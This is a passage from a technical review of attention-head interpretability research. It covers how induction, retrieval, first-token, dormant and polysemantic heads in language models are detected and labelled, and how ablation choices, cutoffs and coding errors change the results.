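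The researchers then tested this without the autoencoders. On random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths, both heads' induction scores rose with the length of the match, but L5H1's score jumped once two or more tokens matched. They also altered real passages with long matches so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while L5H5's stayed near 0.45.

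Whether L5H1 counts as an induction head therefore depends on the text. When a researcher repeats a whole sequence, at least two tokens match from the second token of the repeat onward, so both heads should score well. In Xu's probe sequences, only one token matches. If the 2024 scores carried over to this text, then on 256 tokens with the measured baseline, L5H5's attention of 0.45 on the target would be a selectivity of about 209×, well above Xu's 50× cutoff for induction heads. L5H1's attention of 0.05 would be about 13×, below even the 30× cutoff for a type label. This is only a calculation, because Xu did not survey this model, but it shows how two reasonable induction detectors could count one head or two in the same layer.

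The number of copies also matters. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest copy, head 6 to the first copy, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also spread its attention over the copies, but included the tokens around the usual target. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it.

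Most of these differences don't show up in a text with two copies, because there is only one earlier copy to attend to. With more copies, a detector that scores only attention to the latest copy would give head 6 a low score, while one that adds up attention over all copies would treat heads 1, 4 and 6 alike. The study covers a few heads in one model, mostly on one phrase, so it is unclear how often these differences would change a survey's count.

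### A head that matches by rhyme

Changing the text does not help when the detector tests for the wrong kind of match. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5. They compute the usual induction score, but on a standard dataset instead of random strings.

They found induction heads in all parts of the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in later layers match more loosely. The score detects some of these later heads but does not measure the loose matching, because it counts only identical tokens as matches.

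One of their examples is a head that responds to rhyme. In a poem, the word "gleam" is split into two tokens, and from the second token the head attends strongly to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line. "Gleam" has not appeared before, so a literal induction head would have no earlier copy to match.

To see why the head attends there, the researchers broke its attention score into features. The query and key vectors are each approximately a sum of contributions from the features active at their positions, so their product is a sum over pairs of features:

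$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, G_{ab},$$

where $f_a(i)$ is how strongly feature $a$ is active at position $i$, and $G_{ab}$ is a number fixed by the head's weights. In a literal induction head, the pairs with the largest contributions have the form "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". In the rhyming head, the query feature is an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature is a line break after an "ee" sound.

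The researchers did the same for what the head writes. The main feature it reads at the attended position is "the current token is a line break", and the main feature it writes is "say a line break". A literal induction head attending there would do the same. The head raises the probability of a line break after "gleam" because a line break followed "dream". It differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit, and its OV circuit copies as usual.

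Under Olsson and colleagues' two-part definition, this head would do well on copying and badly on prefix matching, even on ordinary text. The head responded to a rhyme in the text, but the score does not include that response. The researchers also saw it do standard induction on a repeated "I'm", so the detector may still detect it. Its literal score is probably too low rather than zero, and whether it gets the label depends on the cutoff.

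Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, items at the same place in two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". They do not report how many such heads there are or what happens when they remove one, and they base the feature analysis of the rhyming head on individual examples. The study shows that literal detectors undercount induction-like heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, but it does not measure the size of the undercount.

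### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht and colleagues built a detector for one kind of loose induction. Models often split a word into several tokens, so "waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers suspected that some heads copy such words as a unit, and called these concept induction heads.

Their detector works as follows. The model reads a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again and a final "w". The researchers save a head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w". They then run the model on a corrupted version, in which they have replaced everything before the line break with other random tokens, and insert the saved output at the same position. Finally, they measure how much this raises the probability of "ax", the second token of the word. Averaged over a set $C$ of multi-token names and phrases,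 the score is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted text with the head's saved output}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted text})\Big].$$

The head's output enters one step before the model needs to predict "ax". If it still raises the probability of "ax", the head has probably carried information about the whole word. A token-copying score, computed for comparison, replaces the word with random tokens and measures the probability of the very next token.

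The researchers scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b on two measures. The scores were not correlated, and the highest-scoring heads on each measure overlapped little. Concept heads might just copy several tokens at a time, whatever the tokens are. To check this, they measured the heads' effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as for real words.

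Token-copying heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-copying heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". A standard induction detector misses concept heads because random tokens contain no multi-token words to copy, and because on ordinary text it would score attention to the first token of a word while these heads attend to the last. The two positions are the same only when the word is a single token.

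Ablation supports the distinction between concept heads and token-copying heads. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the top concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. After the top token-copying heads were ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat verbatim. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of ablating the token-copying heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

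Some heads copy both tokens and concepts. The head with the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, and one of the concept heads has a next-token attention score of 0.20 on random tokens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* requires a score of at least 0.1 for the induction label, so a head like this could get the label if it also ranked high enough. The comparison is rough because Feucht and colleagues weight attention by the size of the value vectors. Still, a survey may count a few concept heads as ordinary induction heads while missing most of them.

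### Finding answers that the text does not state literally

Retrieval heads find a relevant passage in a long text and bring its content to the answer. The standard detector credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model generates. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested what this rule misses. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks a question that the model can answer only by understanding the fact. In one of their illustrations, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" to help produce the answer "Yuki", but the rule gives it no credit because the two tokens differ.

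Their alternative, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), measures what a head writes. For each earlier position $j$, it computes

$$\phi_j = a_{tj}\,\big(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\big),$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the head's attention from the current position $t$ to $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the model's score for the correct token $y$. A head that attends strongly to the passage but writes nothing useful gets a score near zero. LOCOS then adds up $\phi_j$ over the passage and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text. The paper gives an invented example with a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens. The passage contributes 4.7 to the score of the right answer, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The difference is about 4.5.

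The test was to ablate the 50 highest-scoring heads under each rule and measure how well the model still answered NoLiMa questions. The measure is ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Rule for choosing the 50 heads | Questions used for scoring heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| No heads ablated | – | 0.401 |
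| Literal match | Literal | 0.292 |
| Literal match | NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention to the passage only | NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | NoLiMa | 0.000 |

The table shows that the improvement came from changing the rule rather than the text. Applying the literal rule to NoLiMa questions instead of literal ones made the selection slightly worse. The highest score of any head under this rule also fell from 0.97 to 0.03, because on NoLiMa the attended token rarely matches the generated one. Switching to an attention-only version of LOCOS, which drops the requirement that tokens match and compares attention inside and outside the passage, accounts for a little over half of the fall from 0.337 to zero. Measuring what the head writes accounts for the rest.

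The result held up reasonably well in the other models. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five of six models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. But the attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It did better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

LOCOS selects heads that push the model toward the right answer, so ablating them might hurt performance whatever text they draw on. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which also push toward the right answer but draw on text outside the passage. Performance stayed near its starting level.

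The results do not show that non-literal retrieval heads are a separate type. Ablating the LOCOS heads also damaged literal retrieval in five of the six models. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, ablating the heads found by the literal rule did more damage than ablating the LOCOS heads in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models. The individual labels are also uncertain. When the researchers ranked heads by a direct measure of causal effect, the top ten shared only two heads with LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

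### Changing the position or the training text

Xu ran two checks of whether labels were stable in the 124-million-parameter model. The first repeated the classification at five positions in the text (50, 100, 150, 200 and 255) instead of only the last. Eleven of the 14 self heads and 7 of the 9 previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions, for a total of 18 of 23 (78%). Xu attributes most of the changes to confusion between the self and previous-token types. The check did not cover the five induction heads, because their target exists only at the position where the repeated token occurs.

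Some of the changes could also come from the cutoff, because selectivity depends on text length. If the baseline averages over the tokens available at each position, a head needs about 11% of its attention on the target to reach 30× at position 255, but about 38% at position 50. A head that puts the same share of its attention on the target at both positions could therefore lose its label at the earlier one.

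In a second check, Xu tested whether changing the training text changed the labels. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for 17,600 steps, then on another collection, OpenWebText, for 8,000 more. Xu ran the induction detector before and after the switch. The same five heads scored at least 50× both times, and the share of first-token heads stayed at 20.1%. Further training on similar text did not move induction to other heads. Xu points out that both collections are English web text and that the second phase was short, so training on code or other languages might have a larger effect.

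Retraining a model from scratch is a bigger change. Xu trained six copies of the 51-million-parameter model, differing only in random seed. All six learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but the heads Xu's method picked out for the task differed from copy to copy. In one copy they were all in layer 0, and in the other five they were in layers 5 to 7.

Xu used one fixed batch of synthetic sequences for every model and lists this as a limitation. The two checks on the 124-million-parameter model did not change the kind of text the detector ran on. For the three larger models, Xu did not systematically test whether a different batch would give the same labels.

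## Can each head be given a single type?

Some heads fit two types on the same text. Xu found that head L11H14 (head 14 of layer 11) in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for the induction target. On 256 tokens, the head therefore puts 43–53% of its attention on the first token and 19–33% on the induction target, depending on whether the baseline for each type includes the other type's target. Ablating this head alone halved accuracy on the induction test, which was 3.7% before the ablation.

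Whether L11H14 counts as an induction head depends on how a survey assigns labels. A single-type rule gives each head only the type on which it scores highest, so L11H14 is labeled a first-token head and left out of the induction count. A per-type screen checks one type at a time and keeps every head above the cutoff, so L11H14 gets both labels. The single-type rule makes the percentages add up to coverage but lowers the induction count.

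L11H14 seems to matter about as much for induction as heads that are labeled induction heads. In Xu's 124-million-parameter model, ablating any one of the three main induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 16.1%, a loss of between a third and three fifths. The comparison is rough because half of 3.7% is only about 37 of the 2,000 test sequences.

Xu recommends the per-type screen for models with many first-token heads, but does not use it for every type. Xu counts a head as part of a model's induction circuit if its induction selectivity is high enough, whatever else it attends to. For the previous-token circuit, the head must pass a cutoff and also score higher on previous-token attention than on any other type. So when Xu compares the sizes of the two circuits, the labelling rules differ as well as the cutoffs. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads belong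 to both circuits, so even a sharp previous-token head can pass the induction cutoff.

### First-token heads in three larger models

The choice of rule matters most when one type is very common. By the single-type rule, Xu found that first-token heads make up 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B, with OLMoE in between. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which applies the same rule to the same models, puts the range at 52% to 81%. Its layer-by-layer counts for the fully trained models give 81% for OLMo 1B, but 58% for Pythia 1B:

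| Layers | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| 2–3 | 0 of 16 | 30 of 32 |
| 4–12 | 61 of 72 | 140 of 144 |
| 13–15 | 13 of 24 | 37 of 48 |
| All | 74 of 128 | 207 of 256 |

The published share for Pythia 1B therefore ranges from 52% to 58%, a difference of about seven heads. This is small compared with the gap between the models, but more than twice the number of heads in Pythia 1B's induction circuit.

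The same counts show how the first-token label can hide a head's other types. Every head in layer 4 has this label in both models. Yet L4H4 is one of the three heads in Pythia 1B's induction circuit, and Xu uses it as the example of an induction head in that model. L4H12 is one of the two heads that Xu credits with nearly all of OLMo 1B's induction ability. A survey that gave each head a single type would count both as first-token heads. In OLMo 1B, only 49 heads would be left for the other types and the unclassified heads, 32 of them in layers 0 and 1.

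Xu also suggests that first-token heads crowd out weaker signs of induction. The share of heads whose induction selectivity clears the noise floor is 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE, and Xu says this share correlates with how dominant first-token heads are. OLMoE does not fit this pattern, because more than 70% of its heads are first-token heads, as in OLMo 1B, yet the share that clears the floor is almost six times as high.

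A head's type can also change during training. In OLMo 1B, 7% of heads were first-token heads after 117 billion training tokens and 70% after 264 billion, though Xu sampled no checkpoint in between. In Pythia 1B the share rose more gradually. Of all the heads in either the induction circuit that first formed or the final one, only about a third were in both. Some of the early induction heads became first-token heads, and group ablation indicated that induction no longer depended on them. Others became duplicate-token heads, and ablating those still damaged induction. Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction. If so, a head labelled duplicate-token can still be part of the induction circuit, which a single label would hide.

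### 510 heads out of 512

mlxterp's *Tutorial 5*, a guide to a software library for inspecting language models, gives an even more lopsided result. It runs the library's head-type detector on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in a version that stores each weight in 4 bits. The model has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 in total. On the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with a cutoff of 0.3, the detector labels 510 heads as first-token, 22 as current-token (Xu's self heads) and 12 as previous-token.

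These labels add up to 544, so some heads must have more than one. At most two heads lack the first-token label, so at least 30 of the other 34 labels belong to first-token heads. The tutorial separately finds 14 induction heads on repeated random tokens, also with a cutoff of 0.3, and at least 12 of those must be first-token heads too.

The tutorial shows how to call the detector but not how the detector computes its scores. If it averages a head's attention to the first token over all positions, which is the usual method, a nine-word sentence is too short for a cutoff of 0.3. From the first position a head can attend only to the first token, from the second it has two choices, and so on. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens therefore scores

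$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This is 0.31 for nine tokens, 0.29 for ten (the length if a start marker is added), and 0.02 for 256. A head with no preference would therefore score about 0.3 on this sentence.

Even so, most of the 510 heads probably do prefer the first token. A head that spread its attention evenly would score the same on first-token and current-token attention, but only 22 heads have the current-token label. The cutoff is so low for this sentence, though, that even a mild preference passes. The result also conflicts with Xu's finding that layers 0 and 1 contain no first-token heads in any of the three larger models, at any stage of training. In the tutorial, at least 62 of the 64 heads in those layers have the first-token label. The models differ, but Xu cites an earlier observation of the same lack of first-token heads in Llama-2-7B,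 so the short text is the likelier explanation.

### Does a first-token head do anything?

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. If the value vector at the first token is close to zero, attending there makes the head's output close to zero, and the head is dormant. On this account, "first-token head" describes what a head does when it is dormant.

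The same head could be active on other text. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. If B is the first token, the head looks idle wherever A is missing. L11H14 may work like this, with a weak preference for its induction target, but average attention can't show whether it splits its attention in every sequence or switches from one sequence to the next. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads use such rules.

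*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compares several ways to find dormant heads. One group of scores uses attention weights, another uses value vectors and another uses the head's output:

| Score | The head may be inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how spread out they are) | low |
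| Size of the first token's value vector | small |
| Average size of all value vectors | small |
| Size of the head's output at the last token | small |
| Average size of the head's output | small |

Each score also has a version divided by the layer average, which makes 12 in total. Even the two most similar scores, those for output size, overlap only partly in the heads they label. In Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the heads labelled by either score were labelled by both. For the two value-vector scores, the figure was 47%.

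To find out which score identifies heads that really are inactive, the researchers removed heads while 14 models answered multiple-choice questions. For each question, they computed the scores, set the outputs of the labelled heads to zero and checked the model's answer. They varied the cutoffs so that they removed up to about 30% of heads, and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. These are the averages over the 14 models:

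| Benchmark | Heads chosen by first-token attention | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 6.90% | 14.45% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen using the same questions that measure the result. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. On MMLU, the paper gives separate results in three models for one score, the average output size relative to the layer. Removing heads by that score alone reached an average of 8.6%, compared with 2.6% for first-token attention. Measuring the output after the output matrix instead of before it gave 8.3%.

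Figures for individual models are much less stable than the averages. On PIQA, first-token attention identified none of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B as removable but 31.3% of those in its instruction-tuned version, although the paper also finds that fine-tuning barely changes how heads score.

First-token attention did worst in the OLMo-2 models, where it could identify only 0.4–2.1% of heads as removable on MMLU, while the best other scores identified 8–21%. One reason is that idle attention does not always go to the first token. OLMo-2-7B divides it between the first token and a later one, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. A detector that measures only attention to the first token would give such heads a low score.

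First-token attention also varies with the text. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers set the cutoffs so that each score labelled 15% of heads. For first-token attention, this required a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The MMLU prompts are long (about 3,000 tokens, including five worked examples), and the PIQA prompts contain no examples. The labelled heads on MMLU were concentrated in later layers and included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA they included more than half the heads in layer 3. For relative output size, the cutoffs stayed between 0.435 and 0.473, and the labelled heads were spread similarly over the layers on all three benchmarks.

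The 12% figure is an average share of heads per question, since the researchers chose the heads separately for each question. It doesn't mean that 12% of a model's heads never do anything. The researchers also cite a 2024 experiment in which Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that was dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code from GitHub, so dormancy, like first-token attention, depends on the text the head is processing.

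These results suggest that many first-token heads do contribute to the output. In the OLMo-2 models, first-token attention was among the worst guides to which heads a model can do without, whereas it would be a good guide if first-token heads were generally idle. The 12% can't be compared directly with Xu's 54–78%, because Xu's three models are not among the 14 and the experiment was not designed to remove more than about 30% of heads.

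In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) ablated groups of heads at successive training checkpoints and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size. In two models, removing the first-token heads already did damage about 2 billion training tokens before their first-token attention had formed. Conversely, at one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them had no more effect than removing the random groups.

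Xu concludes that attention patterns and functions are different things. The result for first-token heads supports this, but it does not show that attending to the first token is itself useful. If Xu chose the heads by their final type, the early damage shows only that they did something before they became first-token heads. They may or may not have kept doing it afterwards.

The dormant-head results also show that a head can be useful without scoring highly for any listed function. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scores every head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for eight functions, including retrieval, syntax and mathematical calculation. Fewer than 7% of the 1,024 heads have an importance score above 0.001. In the same model, the dormant-head study could remove only 11% of heads without losing accuracy on MMLU. By these figures, more than four fifths of the heads are neither important for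 the eight functions nor removable together without losing accuracy.

### Every head in GPT-2 small

Screening for one type at a time can find a head with two roles only if the suite has a detector for both. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small without a fixed list of types, using the sparse autoencoders that had helped them tell L5H1 from L5H5.

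These autoencoders work on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature is a direction $d_i$ in that combined space, so it can be cut into 12 slices, one for each head. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For example, if one head's slice has length 0.6 and the other 11 have length 0.05 each, that head's share is 0.6/1.15, or 52%. With equal slices, it would be 8%.

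For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest share, read passages where those features were active, and judged whether the ten had anything in common:

| The ten features | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| In two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues estimated from the first row that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. That estimate counts a head as polysemantic even if only one of its ten features doesn't fit. If heads with one or two exceptions count as having a single role, the figure falls to 85%. The choice of how much variety to allow therefore works like a cutoff on a score.

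The paper's summary gives the share of heads with more than one role as "at least 90%". The researchers looked at only ten features per head, so some of the 14 heads that seemed to have a single role may have others further down the list. If this were the only possible error, "at least" would be right. But the researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed more abstract themes that connect a head's features. For example, all ten features they examined for H5.10 respond to the general subject of the text. They classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated, but noted that it could equally be a single-role "context" head. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 90%.

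The method also ignores how often a head performs each role. A feature's share depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so a role that appears once in a million tokens counts as much as one that appears in every sentence. The method also tends to miss behaviour that several heads produce together, because the ten features are the ones that depend most on a single head. Some heads known to help with sentences like the Mary and John example showed no matching features, perhaps because that is not their main role.

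The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoders. The top features of H10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and helps complete the random strings at the end of web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task, ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10 separately, and measured the rise in prediction error. H10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This is good evidence that H10.2 has two roles, but the 90% estimate is based on 130 heads, and similar tests of other heads on ordinary web text gave messier results.

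### One head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues found a clearer example in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified a head in an early layer that helps the model track the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to a previous one. On a wide range of text, Luger and colleagues saw the head do two other things. The model splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the parts of split words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

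They collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it is most active, to check that the three behaviours differ inside the head as well as in the text. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Nearly every example they looked at belonged to one of the three, though the descriptions of the behaviours are not exact. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, and they could not explain why.

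None of the standard labels would fit this head well. In a split year or a word split in two, the head attends to the token just before the current one, so a previous-token detector would pick up part of the behaviour on ordinary text. On line breaks, the head attends to an earlier copy of the same token, which is the pattern a duplicate-token detector measures. Random tokens would contain few split words or years, and a researcher who samples them might leave out line breaks. The head could therefore get either label, both or none, depending on the text and the cutoff, and a reader would learn nothing about line width from either label.

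Another head in the same model was much harder to classify. It helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. On other text it attends to whatever passage is about to become relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Its vectors form one continuous cloud instead of clusters. The features involved differ completely from task to task, but the head's key and query weights map many of them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, a general lookup of relevant content, but they are not fully convinced because they cannot yet describe the role precisely enough to test it on new examples. Like H5.10, the head has one role or many depending on how broadly the researcher describes it.

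### How common are polysemantic heads?

The 2024 inspection of GPT-2 small still seems to be the only published count that covers every head in a model. Luger and colleagues write that they found the line-width head without much searching and expect to find more like it, but they do not estimate how many. Xu says heads with several high selectivities are common in larger models but does not count them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, says polysemanticity appears to grow with model size but gives no measurements. GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, so the count of its heads cannot show whether heads with several functions are more common in larger models.

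*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) looks for heads with several roles within a single task, translation. It examines heads that link related words and tests whether raising a head's attention on a particular relation to 0.99 makes the translations more accurate. It identifies "general-purpose" heads that help with different relations and language directions, and names five as the most notable examples in EuroLLM 1.7B, EuroLLM 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. The paper suggests that these heads write some shared information useful for several tasks, which would make them more like the answer-selection head than the line-width head.

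*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) defines polysemantic heads in image generation models by removing each head and measuring how the model's ability to distinguish pairs of images, such as a red square and a blue one, changes. A head is polysemantic if the change exceeds a cutoff for more than one feature, for example colour and shape. This definition makes polysemantic heads easy to count, but the count depends on the test, because lowering the cutoff or adding features can only increase it.

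Researchers have also misread the estimate for GPT-2 small. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites 2024 work as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads, apparently referring to this inspection. Kissane and colleagues did write a brief description of every head, though they spent little time on each and called the result a rough guide. They claimed that most heads do several things, not that nobody can tell what they do. A survey that counted the 90% as unclassified would greatly understate how well the model is understood.

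The same 2025 paper questions whether the head is the right unit to label. It trains a replacement for the attention layer, made of many small units with narrower jobs than a head, and reports that about 25% of these units correspond to behaviour spread over several of the original heads. If that is right, a single-type rule can also fail because a behaviour may belong to a group of heads rather than to any one of them. Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, also suspect that such behaviours exist, but say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The two papers may be using different standards of evidence. A trained unit can draw on several heads because the model's behaviour does, or because the training method happened to divide it up that way, whereas Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that can be understood only by examining several heads together.

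## How can a label be tested by removing the head?

Researchers can ablate a labelled head in several ways, and the choice can change whether the label passes the test.

### Four kinds of ablation

| Ablation | What replaces the head's normal output | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model never met this input in training |
| Mean | The head's average output over many texts | The average may resemble no real output |
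| Resample | The head's output on another text | The result depends on the text drawn |
| Uniform attention | The output the head would give if it attended evenly to all available tokens | The head still writes something |

Rushing and Nanda (2024) define the first three this way in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, but the names are not standard. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for the fourth kind. A uniform-attention ablation is arguably the most direct test of a survey label, because it removes the attention pattern that the label is based on and leaves the OV circuit in place. The other three remove both, so a drop in performance might come from losing something the label does not describe.

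Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a reason why zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. Suppose a component takes the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

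$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement the model is reading, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

Suppose a component has a value of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on true statements and +4 on false ones, so the component now signals "false" more strongly than it does in normal use. Using the mean is safer, but it can also give a large dose when the normal difference is small. If the two values in another pair are 4.6 and 4.4, replacing the 4.6 with 4 gives a dose of −5. A head's output is a list of numbers, so it has no single dose, but the same problem applies to each direction in it.

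### Zeroing the wrong numbers

The code can also remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix. If $z_h$ is head $h$'s 64 numbers and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that acts on them, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h.$$

To remove head $h$, the code must set $z_h$ to zero before the matrix multiplication. Zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers that come out of the multiplication is a natural mistake. The matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so this removes a little of every head's contribution and leaves most of head $h$'s.

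Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect. The task was to continue sequences such as "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3", where each w is a common word and the correct next word is w4. Huang ablated GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time, once with the faulty code and once with the correct code, and recorded how far the log-probability of w4 fell.

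The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Two random lists of five from 144 heads would have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the faulty code did no better at finding the important heads than a random draw might. In DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common.

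The average gap between the two methods was 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). That is about a sixth of the effect of the top five heads (0.412), though Huang calls the two comparable. It is more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head (0.029).

The faulty code runs without an error and produces a ranking that looks reasonable, so a reader cannot detect the mistake from the results. Huang's own code tests that only the chosen head's numbers become zero. Xu describes zeroing heads before the output matrix, which is the correct place.

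### Floors and ceilings

Even a correct ablation is uninformative if the measure cannot change in response. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it answered 199 of 200 correctly, so accuracy can fall, but only if an ablation makes the model score another word above the correct one.

Log-probability avoids both problems. On the copying task, the average was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44% for the right word. Ablating one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, enough to reduce the probability from 44% to about 29%. If no other word is above 29%, accuracy stays the same even though the probability of the right word has fallen by a third. On addition, the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, which can still fall.

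### Controls

Huang used half of the copying sequences to choose the top five heads and the other half to measure their effect. Without this split, some heads would be chosen by luck and their effects would look too large. Huang also compared the five with two random controls, making 1,000 draws of each. For the first control, Huang drew five heads from all 144. For the second, Huang drew replacements from the same layers as the top five, leaving out the five themselves.

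| Five heads | Average effect (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No draw of either kind reached 0.412. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of draws and $k$ is the number that matched or beat the chosen heads, so here it is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The draws took little compute because Huang averaged the already known effects of ablating single heads. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when all five heads are removed at once.

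The result supports the claim that the model uses these five heads on this task, but not that they are induction heads. Three of them are in layer 0, where the standard account says an induction head cannot exist because it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The other two are L1H3 and L11H0. None of the GPT-2 small induction heads named earlier (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10) is among the five, although the task is a textbook case of induction. One possible reason is that when one induction head is removed, the others compensate, whereas every later layer depends on layer 0.

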